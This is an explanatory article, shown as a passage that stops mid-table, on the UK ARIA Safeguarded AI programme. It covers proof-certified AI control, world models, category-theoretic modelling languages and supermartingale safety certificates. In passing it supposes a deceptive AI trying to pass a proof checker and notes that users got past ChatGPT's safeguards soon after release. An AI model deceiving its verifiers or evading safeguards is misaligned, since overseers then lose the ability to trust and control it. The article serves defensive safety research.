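# The UK's Safeguarded AI programme and its bet on mathematical models of the world

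## What is Safeguarded AI, and what did it bet on?

Safeguarded AI is a research programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds high-risk science. It began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. ARIA's web page for the programme, *Safeguarded AI*, lists a budget of £59m. The founding idea was that before anyone gives an AI system control of something important, such as a power grid, they should have a mathematical proof that the AI system will stay within stated safety limits. Such a proof has to cover the grid as well as the AI system, so someone must first describe the grid mathematically. The programme set out to design a new language for writing such descriptions and to build the software around it.

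### A funder built around its directors

The UK government modelled ARIA on DARPA, the American defence research agency that funded the forerunner of the internet. Its policy statement, *Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA)* (2021), sets out the design. Ministers would choose neither the topics nor the projects, and they accepted that most programmes might fail. A small number of programme managers (ARIA calls them programme directors) would each serve three to five years and run one programme based on their own scientific vision. In the statement's imaginary example, an engineer who wants to develop a flying personal vehicle gets £20m over five years, needs only two approvals for each decision, and can start and stop projects as the evidence comes in.

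ARIA kept to this model. Its framework agreement with the government, as quoted in PoliticsHome's *Thinking allowed*, grants it "total autonomy over research and project choice". In ARIA's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026), its chair, Matt Clifford, called the directors' freedom to stop projects and redirect funding the essence of good stewardship in such a risky field. One drawback is that the person best placed to notice that a programme's central idea is failing is also the one who came up with it.

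David Dalrymple, a software engineer who goes by "davidad", directed Safeguarded AI. He had co-invented the cryptocurrency Filecoin, worked at Twitter, and spent five years working on how mathematics could make AI trustworthy. In February 2024 he published his programme thesis, which he revised after public comment. A programme thesis is the document in which an ARIA director explains what a programme will try and why. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) set a target for the end of the programme and a longer-term one. The first was a convincing demonstration, in at least one narrow domain, of an AI tool that beats existing practice on both performance and robustness. Full deployment in that domain had to be worth billions of pounds, and his examples included balancing electricity grids and optimising clinical trials. The longer-term target was a scientific consensus that AI with quantitative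 safety guarantees is workable, which he hoped would let rival developers agree to use their most powerful systems only with such guarantees.

### What it means to prove a system safe

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a design or program has a stated property in every case its model covers. For example, an engineer might want to show that the traffic lights on two crossing roads are never green at the same time. Watching the lights for a month would test only the traffic patterns that occurred that month, but she can prove the property from the controller's rules. Suppose the rules are that only one light can change at a time, and that a light can leave red only while the other is red. Both lights start at red. When both are red, only one can change, so the other stays red. When only one is red, it must stay red until the other returns to red. At least one light is therefore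 always red, whatever the traffic does and however long the lights run.

But the proof covers nothing else. The model doesn't include drivers or wiring, so a driver could still run the red light, or a short circuit could switch on a green lamp that the controller had left off. To prove something about collisions, the engineer has to add both to the model. Since some drivers do run red lights, she can then hope to prove only that collisions will be rarer than some stated rate.

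Dalrymple's design has the same parts. The world model is a mathematical description of the possible states of a system and its surroundings (here, the lights, cars, drivers and wiring) and of how they change. The safety specification is a precise statement of what must not happen, often with an upper limit on its probability. The verifier is a program that checks a proof that the system meets the specification, given the world model.

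*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, May 2024) set out the general form of this design. Its seventeen authors included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and Nora Ammann, who later took over the ARIA programme. The paper used "guaranteed safe AI" for a family of research agendas, including Dalrymple's, that share the three components but differ in how strong a guarantee they seek. The strictest guarantees are a formal proof that the system always obeys its specification, or a sound upper bound on the probability that it does not. The loosest is an estimate of that bound that becomes more accurate with more computing time. Dalrymple widened his own plans to admit such estimates in the revised thesis. The definition also demands a lot of the world model, which should cover every future effect of the AI system that bears on the specification and,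 where it cannot be exact, should err towards including too much if feasible.

### The gatekeeper workflow

Dalrymple used the word "gatekeeper" for the workflow that joins these parts, and sometimes for the AI that would run it. The workflow starts with a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day. Developers make several copies and train each further for a different job. Some copies, held to roughly human ability, help people write the world model: one talks with scientists, another reads scientific papers, and another works from data. Another copy discusses risks and benefits with groups of people and turns what they agree on into draft specifications. All of these drafts enter a shared record as proposed changes, much as programmers submit changes to shared code, and human reviewers inspect each one before it takes effect.

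Another copy, possibly far beyond human ability, becomes the system that will do the actual work, such as dispatching electricity. Its developers train it to perform well and to be easy to prove things about. They then use AI to search for a proof that this system meets the specification. If the search succeeds, it produces a proof certificate, which may be hard to find but is easy to check mechanically, just as anyone can multiply two numbers to confirm a factorisation that took a computer months. A small checking program, itself formally verified, examines the certificate. If the certificate passes, operators may deploy the system for that task in that setting.

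Nobody has to trust the AI that found the proof. An unreliable or deceptive AI may fail to produce a proof, but a sound checker will reject a false one. People must instead trust the world model and the specification, which AI systems also help to draft. Human reviewers are the main defence against flaws in those drafts. This may be why Dalrymple kept the drafting models near human level, and it is certainly why he wanted a language that both people and machines could read.

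### Why testing was not enough

Developers in 2024 mostly judged a model's safety in two ways. In an evaluation, they put a finite set of questions to the model, sampled its answers, and released it if the share of unsafe answers was low enough. In red-teaming, skilled users tried to provoke the worst behaviour they could, and the developers released the model if these users found nothing. Dalrymple objected that, although failing a test gives good evidence of a problem, passing is only weak evidence of safety, because users may phrase things in ways the testers never tried. Users also build software that calls a model repeatedly and feeds its answers back to it, which creates far more situations than any list of questions can cover.

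As an example, Dalrymple and colleagues noted that users got round ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, despite months of evaluation. They also imagined a driverless car that completes a million miles without a human stepping in. That record suggests a failure rate below one in a million miles, but only while road conditions stay the same, and people may drive more aggressively around driverless cars once they are used to them.

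What Dalrymple wanted was a condition of this form:

$$\text{for every } C \in I: \quad \Pr(\text{unsafe outcome} \mid C) \le p$$

Here $I$ is a family of plausible starting conditions, usually infinite, $C$ is any one of them, and $p$ is the highest risk people have agreed to accept. A test samples only some cases, but a proof of this statement covers every member of $I$, so an adversary who searches $I$ for the worst case cannot find one where the risk exceeds $p$.

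Testing and proof differ less than they seem to, because the proof doesn't cover anything outside $I$ or anything the world model gets wrong. The tester assumes that deployment will resemble the test, while the prover assumes that the model includes what will actually happen. The prover's advantage is that her assumption is explicit, so other people can inspect and attack it.

Dalrymple and colleagues also cited the history of bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but a deeper theory of civil engineering later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. This is a good argument for understanding how a structure behaves, but a weaker one for proof, because bridge engineers also rely on safety margins and inspections and rarely use machine-checked proofs.

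### Three doubts, and an arm to answer each

Few researchers were working on guarantees of this kind. Dalrymple thought this was because many people believed such guarantees were impossible, or too slow and costly to be worth having. He divided this scepticism into three doubts and assigned an arm of the programme to each.

The toolkit arm, which he called "Scaffolding", had to contend with doubts that anyone could formally specify what it means for a system to be safe in the real world. It was meant to build a modelling tool for people who understand power grids or epidemics but are not mathematicians. Their models would have to fit together, so that a lockdown in the epidemic model would change electricity demand in the grid model.

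The machine-learning arm faced the economic objection that, even with such a specification, a system that provably satisfies it could not compete with one trained without that constraint. To rebut this, researchers would have to train a controller with proven safety bounds for some complex and significant system, at least in simulation, and show that it outperforms uncertified controllers in both normal operation and adverse events.

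Even if they managed it, perhaps nobody would use the result, because the economy would adopt mainstream AI instead. The applications arm was meant to get an organisation to put a safeguarded system into production and keep it running.

Dalrymple thought that success on any one of these fronts would make the programme valuable, and success on all of them would mark out a scalable path to safe transformative AI. The claim about partial success needs some care, because each doubt assumes that the one before it has been answered. A language for specifying safety does little for AI safety unless someone, inside or outside the programme, supplies systems that can pass the check.

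### Why this was a bet made in advance

The designers had to settle the foundations of a general language before anyone could try most of its uses. Dalrymple's diagram of the programme puts the theory at the bottom, then the software that implements it, then the interface and machine-learning work, and finally the applications, with each layer resting on the one below. He wanted generality from the outset because harms cross from one domain to another, and because he thought no fixed list of the kinds of thing in the world would ever be long enough. The alternative was to take an existing notation for power grids, prove one controller safe, and generalise from the experience. Two years later Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, the second version of the thesis, still called the theory and infrastructure work "long-horizon technical bets".

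Dalrymple planned to fund theory first, but after early feedback he moved a preliminary round of applications work from last place to second, so that people with real problems could state their requirements and draft models by hand while the language was still unfinished. He told theory researchers not to get too attached to their initial projects, and said they might change course as often as every month. These measures lower the chance of building the wrong language, but the dependency remains, because until a usable version exists, written requirements are only a forecast of what users will want. Dalrymple also said he had yet to figure out how each part could start before the parts it depended on were ready.

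Three terms from economics help in judging a bet like this once circumstances change. A sunk cost is money or effort that no later decision can recover. The standard advice is to ignore it, since a million pounds already spent on a language is no reason to spend another million. But a half-built language may well be worth finishing if it needs only a little more work. Lock-in means continuing on a path because of what one has already built, hired or promised, when one would choose differently if starting afresh. It can happen even to people who reason well, because contracts and specialised staff make changing course expensive. Option value is the worth of being able to decide later, with better information. A funder keeps it by paying for a six-month trial before a five-year project, and gives it up by signing for all five years at the start, perhaps in exchange for a stronger team. ARIA's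 power to stop projects and move money preserves options, while making everything else depend on a single language removes them.

### Timeline, 2024 to late 2026

- February 2024: Dalrymple published the first version of the programme thesis.
- May 2024: *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* appeared.
- July 2024: ARIA was due to tell applicants for theory funding its decisions on the 10th.
- November 2024: ARIA was due to do the same for the first applications teams on the 18th.
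- November 2025: Dalrymple discussed the decision to drop the machine-learning arm in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview dated the 28th.
- February 2026: Kathleen Fisher, formerly of DARPA, became ARIA's chief executive.
- Early 2026: ARIA turned the applications arm towards cybersecurity. Dalrymple became technical advisor and Ammann became programme director.
- May 2026: Ammann published the second version of the thesis, and ARIA issued a call for cybersecurity proposals, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), dated the 20th.
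- By late 2026: ARIA was backing eight cybersecurity projects.

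## What would the new modelling language have to do, and why category theory?

Dalrymple required a world model, written in a new language that both human auditors and software could read, because a claim about only an AI system's inputs and outputs can't express physical safety. An instruction to open a circuit breaker, for example, may be harmless or deadly depending on what the breaker supplies. Claims about only inputs and outputs can still express a few useful properties, such as that a tiny change to a photograph never changes the label a classifier gives it.

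Engineers already have such languages, but each suits one kind of system, and real systems combine several kinds. A power grid involves voltages that change smoothly, breakers that are either open or closed, weather that nobody can forecast exactly, and perhaps a neural network controlling it. If one team describes the voltages in one language and another team describes the breakers in a different one, nobody can prove anything about the whole grid until someone defines what the two descriptions mean together. Dalrymple concluded that one language should accommodate all these kinds of description.

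This conclusion goes further than the argument requires. Combining a model of voltages with a model of breakers requires a common meaning for only those two kinds of description, and engineers already have one in the theory of hybrid systems, which combine smooth change with sudden switches. A common meaning for all kinds of model is worth having only if people will often need to combine kinds that no existing theory can combine.

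### A language without a list of the world's contents

In computing, an ontology is a list of the kinds of thing that exist in some domain and the relations they can have. One for power grids might list generators, lines and substations, and the relation "supplies". Dalrymple held that no such list would ever be long enough, and in support he quoted *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), an essay in which the AI researcher Richard Sutton argued that general methods of search and learning keep beating systems that have researchers' own knowledge built in. Sutton wrote of the contents of the world that "their complexity is endless", and advised researchers to build in only methods for capturing it.

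Dalrymple's alternative was a meta-ontology, a framework in which people can define whatever kinds of thing they need. Ordinary differential equations are an example. A modeller can declare any quantities she likes and state how fast each one changes, even though the equations have no built-in concept of a generator or a virus. If she later finds that batteries matter, she can add a variable and an equation without changing the language. But she can't easily add a breaker that trips at random, which is why Dalrymple wanted something more general.

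Sutton's essay supports only half of this. It gives a good reason not to fix a list of the world's contents in advance. But unlike search and learning, a modelling language doesn't find anything by itself, and a sceptic could cite the same essay against designing an elaborate mathematical framework by hand.

### States, dynamics and the languages to be unified

A model's state space is the set of all conditions its system could be in. For two traffic lights, it has a few members. For the frequency of a power grid, it is a range of numbers, and for the temperature along a cable, it is a set of curves, which no finite list of numbers can fully describe. Dalrymple wanted to allow all of these, requiring only that the state space be σ-compact, meaning that countably many compact subsets cover it.

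Compact spaces behave in some ways like finite ones, because any collection of open regions that covers a compact space includes a finite number that cover it on their own. The stretch from −1 to 1, ends included, is compact. The number line isn't, because covering it with intervals of length one takes infinitely many of them. But it is σ-compact, because a sequence of compact stretches (−1 to 1, −2 to 2 and so on) covers it. Dalrymple hoped to use this condition in proofs by breaking a claim about an unbounded system into finitely many claims, each about a compact piece.

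He was just as permissive about dynamics, counting any rule that let someone deduce something about one part of a system's history from information about another. The rule need not run forwards in time or separate causes from effects. Ohm's law qualifies, because an engineer can use it to calculate either the current or the voltage from the other.

The thesis has an appendix of modelling languages that Dalrymple hoped to unify, with nineteen entries in five families.

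| Family | What it describes | Entries include |
|---|---|---|
| Differential equations | Quantities that change continuously, with or without random shocks | Ordinary, partial and stochastic equations |
| Markov processes | Systems whose next state depends on the present one and not on the earlier past | Markov chains, decision processes, some kinds of game |
| Hybrid systems | Smooth change interrupted by sudden switches | General stochastic hybrid systems |
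| Petri nets | Tokens that events remove from some places and add to others, like stock in warehouses | Petri nets |
| Probabilistic models | Variables and the chances that link them | Bayesian networks, causal models, probabilistic programs (among them large language models) |

In his April 2024 call for theory proposals, Dalrymple softened the demand to "many, if not all" of a similar list. He also wrote that he cared more about how briefly the language could describe a system than about how hard the resulting computations would be. That makes sense for people who have to read the models, but even when a system can be described briefly, it may be impossible to calculate anything useful about it.

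### Probability and ignorance in one structure

Suppose the maker of a coin guarantees only that it lands heads between 40% and 60% of the time. Each toss involves ordinary chance, but we also don't know the coin's bias, and nobody has given odds on its being 45% rather than 55%. Economists call this second kind of uncertainty Knightian, after Frank Knight. For a safety limit, it would be a mistake to average over the possible biases and treat the coin as fair. If heads stands for a blackout and people have agreed to accept a 50% risk, the coin would pass on its average, although the true risk may be 60%.

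The remedy is to keep every candidate distribution. If $p$ is the chance of heads, the model of the coin is the set

$$K = \{(p,\,1-p) : 0.4 \le p \le 0.6\}$$

This set is convex, which means that any mixture of two members is also a member. Someone who picks at random between a 40% coin and a 60% coin gets heads half the time, and 50% is in the set. Statisticians call a closed, convex set of distributions a credal set. A safety claim has to hold for the worst member of the set. A set with only one member is ordinary probability, and a set in which $p$ can be anything from 0 to 1 represents complete ignorance.

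*Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely (Functional Pearl)* (Liell-Cock and Staton, 2026) illustrates the difference with a puzzle from Daniel Ellsberg. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are green or blue in unknown proportion. Most people would rather bet on red than on either other colour. No single distribution justifies this, because green and blue would each need a chance below one third, and together they have two thirds. With a credal set, the preference makes sense for a cautious bettor, because red has a chance of exactly one third while green could have any chance from zero to two thirds.

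Dalrymple wanted both kinds of uncertainty because some sets of possibilities, such as an attacker's choice of target, have no natural probabilities. He also wanted to allow for processes that never return a result. To handle all three, he pointed to a structure that Mio, Sarkis and Vignudelli had worked out in *Combining Nondeterminism, Probability, and Termination* (2020), in which the probabilities in a distribution may add up to less than one. Under one natural set of rules, a program with the slightest chance of stopping counts as equivalent to one that is certain to stop, so Mio and colleagues also developed a weaker set that avoids this. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel had independently reached nearly the same structure in work on AI safety.

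### When the order of two lines matters

Participants raised a further problem at the programme's first workshop in December 2023. Suppose a program draws a ball from a sealed urn holding black and white balls in unknown proportion, and flips a fair coin. If the ball is black, the program outputs red; if it is white, the program outputs green on heads and blue on tails. Green and blue are equally likely whatever the urn contains, so a bet that wins £1 on blue and loses £1 on green has an average payoff of exactly zero.

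Swapping the first two lines makes the program flip the coin before it draws the ball, which changes nothing physically. But the standard way of composing credal sets lets the unknown proportion depend on what has already happened, as if an adversary could refill the urn after seeing the coin. The ball might be black on heads and white on tails, which gives red and blue half the time each. The same bet is now worth anything from −50p to +50p.

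Mathematicians say that such a structure fails to commute. This is awkward for programmers, who expect to reorder two lines freely when neither uses the other's result. It is worse for people who model with diagrams, because a drawing of two boxes side by side doesn't show which one runs first. Failing to commute also makes bounds looser than necessary, so a safe controller could fail its check.

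The workshop participants wondered whether naming the unknowns would help. Liell-Cock and Staton showed that it does in *Compositional imprecise probability* (2024), which ARIA partly funded. They gave each Knightian choice a label, so that draws with the same label share one unknown proportion and draws with different labels have separate ones. The order then no longer matters. They also proved that without labels, no account can satisfy the ordinary rules for reordering lines and for "if … then … else" and still distinguish one shared urn from two separate ones. Their solution covered only finite sets of outcomes, and they left programs that loop for later.

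### Joining a grid to an epidemic

Dalrymple's example of a lockdown that changes electricity demand shows what joining two models involves. The numbers here are invented. Let $S$ be the share of people who can still catch a disease, $I$ the share who are infected, and $L$ a switch that is 1 during a lockdown and 0 otherwise:

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = -\beta_L S I, \qquad \frac{dI}{dt} = \beta_L S I - \gamma I$$

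The infection rate $\beta_L$ is lower during a lockdown, and $\gamma$ is the recovery rate. The government turns $L$ on when $I$ rises above 2% and off when it falls below 1%. A second team has a model of the grid, in which power stations fail at random and evening demand $D$ is an input. To join the two, someone adds a single rule:

$$D = 40 - 6L \ \text{gigawatts}$$

Neither team has to read the other's equations, because the epidemic model exposes $L$ at its interface, the grid model takes $D$ as an input, and the rule connects the two.

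Dalrymple's call for proposals listed three ways of combining models, and this example uses two. The epidemic model's output is an input to the grid model, and the epidemic model switches between two regimes. The third way is to require systems that run side by side to match at a shared boundary. For example, models of two countries' grids must give the same value for the power flowing through the cable between them.

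Suppose the grid team has proved that the chance of a blackout on any evening is at most one in 10,000 whenever demand lies between 30 and 42 gigawatts. Demand in the joined model is always 34 or 40, so the bound holds there too, however the epidemic develops. But suppose blackouts also send people into crowded shelters, and sick engineers repair faults more slowly. Each team's guarantee then depends on the other's, and the reasoning can become circular.

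A small pair of equations shows what can go wrong:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -x + 2y, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = -y + 2x$$

Each part is stable by itself: $x$ decays to zero if $y$ is held at zero, and $y$ does the same if $x$ is held at zero. But adding the equations gives $d(x+y)/dt = x+y$, so when the parts are joined, any positive disturbance grows without limit. So we can't infer that the whole is stable from the stability of its parts, but we can find its steady states from theirs. The first part is at rest when $x = 2y$ and the second when $y = 2x$. The whole is at rest exactly when both hold, which happens only at $x = y = 0$.

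### What category theory adds

Category theory gives mathematicians a systematic way to tell these cases apart. A category consists of objects, arrows between them, and a rule for joining arrows end to end. In *Can the Most Abstract Math Make the World a Better Place?*, an essay in the science magazine Quanta, Wolchover (2026) gives the example of chess, where positions are the objects and moves are the arrows. The theory covers only how objects relate and combine, not what they are made of, which makes it a natural candidate for describing joins between unlike things.

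Libkind and Myers (2025), in *Towards a double operadic theory of systems*, set out the framework that became central to the programme's theory work. In it every system has an interface, and a wiring pattern specifies how to connect several interfaces. Suppose $X$ and $Y$ are systems, $w$ is a wiring pattern, and $B$ picks out the behaviour that interests the modeller. In the best case, a theorem of this form holds:

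$$B\big(w(X, Y)\big) = w'\big(B(X),\, B(Y)\big)$$

Here $w'$ is the matching way to combine behaviours. The left side is the behaviour of the joined system, and the right side is what we get by combining the behaviours of its parts. The two sides agree for steady states. For many other kinds of behaviour, the right side gives only some of what the whole system can do, and Libkind and Myers recommend studying the difference.

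The word "double" refers to a second kind of arrow. Engineers wire systems together, but they also often replace one system with another. For example, they might replace a grid model that has thousands of substations with a coarse one that has a single demand figure. Libkind and Myers treat such a replacement as a map between systems, and they do the same with steady states and the functions that engineers use to prove stability. A double category has arrows for both wiring and maps, along with squares that record when the two are compatible. With a suitable square, the epidemic team can wire in the coarse grid and know how the result relates to the detailed version. Some earlier frameworks had wiring but no maps, and others allowed maps only between systems with identical interfaces, which rules out this replacement.

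The framework supplies the form of the theorem, but someone still has to prove, for each property and each kind of system, that the property carries over, and sometimes it doesn't.

Much of that was unknown when the programme began. The 2024 appendix lists five questions drafted before the December workshop and seven that came out of it. One was how to build stochastic hybrid systems, the family of models that best fits a power grid, so that they can be joined together, and whether this could extend to partial differential equations. Others concerned how the various diagram languages relate to one another, and how to track changes to a model as programmers track changes to code. The last was whether proofs that the parts are safe could yield a proof that the whole is safe. Unless the answer is at least partly yes, a language for large joined models has little value for safety. In 2024, ARIA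 was therefore funding research to find the foundations as well as work to build them.

### The case for one new language

John Baez, a mathematical physicist and a pioneer of applied category theory, chose not to join the programme. In *Safeguarded AI Meeting*, Baez (2025) guessed that its reasoning was that software built on general abstract mathematics is more flexible and easier to verify. There is some evidence for the flexibility. Baez's team now models epidemics using methods he developed for joining systems, and those methods also helped inspire the framework of Libkind and Myers.

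Epidemic modelling is the best practical example so far. Wolchover recounts that Nate Osgood, a computer scientist who worked on Canada's pandemic response, found that existing software didn't let experts from different fields combine what they knew. He, Baez and others built StockFlow, a software package that lets specialists model separate aspects of an outbreak and then join the models. Baez also pointed out that ordinary software stores "35" without recording whether it means dollars, people or doses. A language with typed interfaces can reject a connection between quantities of different types, such as dollars and doses.

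A common language would also reduce the number of translations needed to connect nineteen formalisms from 171, one for each pair, to nineteen, one for each formalism.

Dalrymple hoped for a general foundation for uncertain knowledge and compared it to the one Edgar Codd proposed for databases in 1970. Codd's idea was to store everything as tables, or "relations", with a precise algebra for combining them. The query language SQL grew out of that idea, and most business data came to be stored in systems built on it. In the 2026 thesis, Ammann kept the comparison and added that the heaviest users would now be AI agents. Codd's success shows how much a good general foundation can be worth, but it came partly from restricting what people could express. Because tables are so simple, software can rearrange a query to run quickly. Dalrymple wanted a language that ruled out almost nothing, which risked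 losing that advantage.

### The case for existing languages

Sceptics can argue that few projects need 171 bridges. A team that wants to certify a grid controller needs perhaps two or three, and can build them by hand in less time than it takes to design a universal centre. Stating the definitions didn't require a new language either, since Dalrymple's call told applicants to set themselves criteria that they could in principle encode in Lean, an existing proof assistant. Lean lacked a ready-made theory of joining dynamical systems and an interface that a grid engineer would tolerate, but researchers could build both on top of it.

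The later paper by Liell-Cock and Staton adds Knightian coin flips to Haskell, an established programming language, using an existing compilation method for probabilistic programs. An ordinary flip becomes a variable with a fixed probability, and a Knightian flip becomes the same kind of variable with its probability left free. The rest of the method is unchanged. Exact answers require $2^k$ calculations for $k$ unknowns, but faster methods can search for the worst case or give a safe, looser bound. The labels this approach depends on came out of category theory, so the paper supports funding the theory but weakens the case for building a whole new platform.

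It is also hard to persuade people to switch. Baez originally hoped that climate modelling would be one of the applications, but he and others told Wolchover that category theorists have made no headway there, partly because the existing models already work well enough. StockFlow has not yet spread among epidemiologists. Amar Hadzihasanovic, who works on Safeguarded AI, told her that when he offers people a better-founded model, they ask how long it will take, and that it requires a large investment before it brings any benefit.

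Not everyone in the programme describes the language as a radical departure. Replying to Baez, Matteo Capucci, another of the funded mathematicians, wrote that much of the work combines existing things, and that the novelty lies mostly in doing all of it at once. Doing it all at once is also the hard part. *Category Theorists in AI* (Baez, 2025) had listed nine ARIA-funded category-theory projects, each with its own formalism or approach, and David Jaz Myers was supposed to integrate the results. *Safeguarded AI (Part 2)* (Azimuth, 2025), a post on Baez's blog, reported that by November 2025 Dalrymple had released all but a few of the teams from the main project. He kept the double operadic theory, a core for programming with categories, and some example applications. Baez was reporting second-hand and apologised for any errors, but if he was right, the programme had given up on merging everything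 its theorists had proposed and had chosen to build the language on one framework.

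## How would a system be proved safe against such a model?

Besides a world model, a proof of safety needs a specification, and Dalrymple gave a sample one in the 2024 thesis. In slightly simplified notation, it is

$$\Pr_{\omega \sim \Omega}\Big[\exists v:\ \text{Harmed}\big(v,\, W(\text{AI}, \omega)\big)\ \text{and not}\ \text{Harmed}\big(v,\, W(\text{nothing}, \omega)\big)\Big] < 10^{-4}$$

$W$ is the world model, which takes the system's controller as an input. $\omega$ stands for everything the controller doesn't determine, such as the weather, equipment faults and other people's choices, and $\Omega$ gives the probability of each possibility. Given a controller and a value of $\omega$, the model produces one complete history. $v$ ranges over people, and "Harmed" is a condition that the modellers must define, such as going without heating for six hours in freezing weather.

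The safety requirement compares two runs of the same circumstances, one with the AI in control and one with the AI doing nothing. The chance that anyone is harmed in the first run but unharmed in the second must be below 1 in 10,000.

### What counts as doing nothing

The comparison keeps the AI from being blamed for harm it didn't cause. If a storm brings down a power line that no controller could have saved, the people who lose power are harmed in both histories, so that harm doesn't count against the AI. Without this allowance, hardly any grid controller could pass, because some customers lose power every winter.

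But the baseline has to be chosen carefully, because a grid soon fails if nobody balances supply and demand. If "nothing" means leaving the grid uncontrolled, almost everyone comes to harm in the do-nothing history. Harm to those people then doesn't count against the AI, so even a reckless controller passes. Control by the grid's present operators would be a better baseline. The formula also doesn't count the people an AI saves, so a controller that prevents a thousand injuries in every run still fails if it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a new one.

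The modellers also need to know what causes harm, as well as how often it occurs. Suppose a person comes to harm 1% of the time under the AI, and 1% of the time if it does nothing. If the same storms cause the harm in both cases, the AI adds none. If the causes are unrelated, then 0.99% of the time she comes to harm under the AI when she would otherwise have been fine, which is 99 times the limit. Accident statistics would be the same either way, so the model has to represent the causes correctly.

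The formula also does not set a time period. A daily risk of 1 in 10,000 grows to about 30% over ten years, so the modellers must decide how long each history lasts.

Dalrymple offered the formula only as an example, and his revised thesis referred readers to research on quantifying harm. The 2026 thesis kept the do-nothing comparison, which Ammann listed among the things the specification language should be able to express.

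The specification counts only people who come to harm under the AI, so if the chance that anyone does is below 1 in 10,000, the specification holds whatever the baseline. Otherwise, the prover has to model both histories side by side, which doubles the number of variables.

### Evidence that is easier to check than to find

Dalrymple took the idea of a proof certificate from computer scientists' work on algorithms that output evidence for their answers. For a physical system, the certificate is often a function that assigns a number to every state. Finding one requires a search among infinitely many candidates, and no method works for all systems. Once one is found, a program can check it by confirming a few inequalities about how the number changes in a single step. The program doesn't have to simulate the system's future, because a theorem that needs to be proved only once extends the single-step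 result to the system's long-run behavior.

The oldest example is the Lyapunov function, which behaves like the energy of a pendulum with friction. It is zero at the state where the system should settle, positive everywhere else, and falls as the system moves. For a quantity that obeys $dx/dt = -x$, $V = x^2$ is a Lyapunov function because $dV/dt = -2x^2$, which is negative except at $x = 0$.

A barrier certificate is a function $h$ used to prove that a system never enters an unsafe region. It is zero or less wherever the system can start and positive throughout the unsafe region. If $h$ always falls when it is at zero, it can't become positive, so the system can't reach the unsafe region. The earlier traffic-light proof had the same structure, because it showed that no permitted change leads from "at least one light is red" to "neither light is red".

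Neither of these suits a system with random shocks, which may push the number up even when the system is well designed. The remedy is to require only that the number doesn't rise on average. Probability theorists call a quantity with this property a supermartingale. A gambler's money in a casino is an example, since the gambler may win any given bet but can't expect to gain from it.

| Certificate | What it proves | What the checker confirms |
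|---|---|---|
| Lyapunov function | The system settles at a chosen state | The function is zero there, positive elsewhere, and falls over time |
| Barrier certificate | The system never enters an unsafe region | The function can't rise through the value that separates safe from unsafe |
| Contraction metric | The system converges on any feasible planned path | The distance between neighbouring paths keeps shrinking |
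| Safety supermartingale | The chance of ever entering the unsafe region is below a limit | The function starts low, is high in the unsafe region, and doesn't rise on average |
| Reach-avoid supermartingale | The system probably reaches its target without entering the unsafe region | The same, and the function falls on average by some minimum amount until the system arrives |
| Branch-and-bound certificate | No case in a large set breaks a limit | The pieces cover the whole set, and each piece respects the limit |
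| Abstract interpretation | A program's or neural network's values stay within stated ranges | Each range contains everything the previous stage could produce |
| Solver proof (in formats such as Alethe and LFSC) | A logical formula has no counterexample | Each step follows from earlier ones by a listed rule |

Dalrymple wanted one certificate language to cover as many of these as possible, so that an AI could combine them. For example, the AI might use logical rules to divide a huge state space into manageable pieces, then find a supermartingale for each piece.

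He wasn't sure that AI could always find such proofs, so his revised thesis also accepted estimates of the risk. The certificate for an estimate is the record of a randomised calculation. The checker confirms that each step is valid and that the random numbers came from a public source, which stops anyone from rerunning the calculation until it gives the answer they want.

### A worked example

Suppose an AI controls a machine whose load has levels from 0 to 10. The load starts at level 1, and every minute it moves up one level with probability 1/4 or down one level with probability 3/4. At level 0 the machine shuts down safely, and at level 10 it fails and injures someone. The task is to prove that the chance of failure is below 1 in 10,000.

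The certificate is the function $V(x) = 3^{x-10}$. From any level between 1 and 9, its average value a minute later is

$$\tfrac14 \cdot 3^{(x+1)-10} + \tfrac34 \cdot 3^{(x-1)-10} = 3^{x-10}\left(\tfrac34 + \tfrac14\right) = V(x)$$

An upward move triples $V$ and a downward move cuts it to a third, but downward moves are three times as likely, so the average stays the same. Its average over all possible histories therefore always equals its starting value, $V(1) = 3^{-9}$. Now $V$ is never negative, and it equals 1 at failure. If the chance of having failed by some minute were greater than $3^{-9}$, those histories alone would push the average above $3^{-9}$, which is impossible. Hence

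$$\Pr(\text{failure}) \le V(1) = 3^{-9} = \frac{1}{19{,}683} \approx 0.00005$$

This is about half the limit, so the machine meets the specification.

This argument is a case of a general theorem, Ville's inequality. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) states that if a supermartingale starts at 1 and is never negative, the chance that it ever reaches $1/\delta$ is at most $\delta$. Dividing $V$ by its starting value puts the example in this form, with failure at $1/\delta = 19{,}683$.

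Someone had to think of the function $3^{x-10}$, but a checker needs only the line of algebra above and the values at levels 1 and 10. It doesn't simulate the machine or even work out the true risk. For this simple system we can calculate the true risk too. If $p$ is the upward probability and $r = (1-p)/p$, it is

$$\Pr(\text{failure}) = \frac{r - 1}{r^{10} - 1}$$

With $p = 1/4$ this comes to about 0.000034. The certificate gives a higher figure because $V$ is still slightly positive at level 0, where the danger has passed.

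### When the probability is uncertain

Now suppose the engineers also face Knightian uncertainty and know only that the upward probability is between 0.2 and 0.3. The old certificate no longer works, because if the probability is 0.3, the average of $3^{x-10}$ rises by 13% a minute. The engineers need a function whose average doesn't rise for any probability in the range.

The function $(7/3)^{x-10}$ has this property. Its average stays constant when the probability is 0.3 and falls when the probability is lower, so the argument holds even if the probability drifts within the range from minute to minute. But the starting value is now $(7/3)^{-9}$, or about 0.0005, which is five times the limit, so the proof fails.

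A failed proof doesn't by itself show that the machine is dangerous, since the bound may be too loose. Here, however, the formula for the true risk gives about 0.00028 at an upward probability of 0.3, so the machine can exceed the limit and no better certificate could prove it safe. The engineers must improve the controller, or measure the probability more precisely and hope that it is lower.

If they could show that the probability never exceeds 0.27, the same kind of certificate would still fail, although the machine would be safe:

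| Highest upward probability | Bound from this kind of certificate | True worst-case risk | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.00005 | 0.00003 | Safe, and the proof succeeds |
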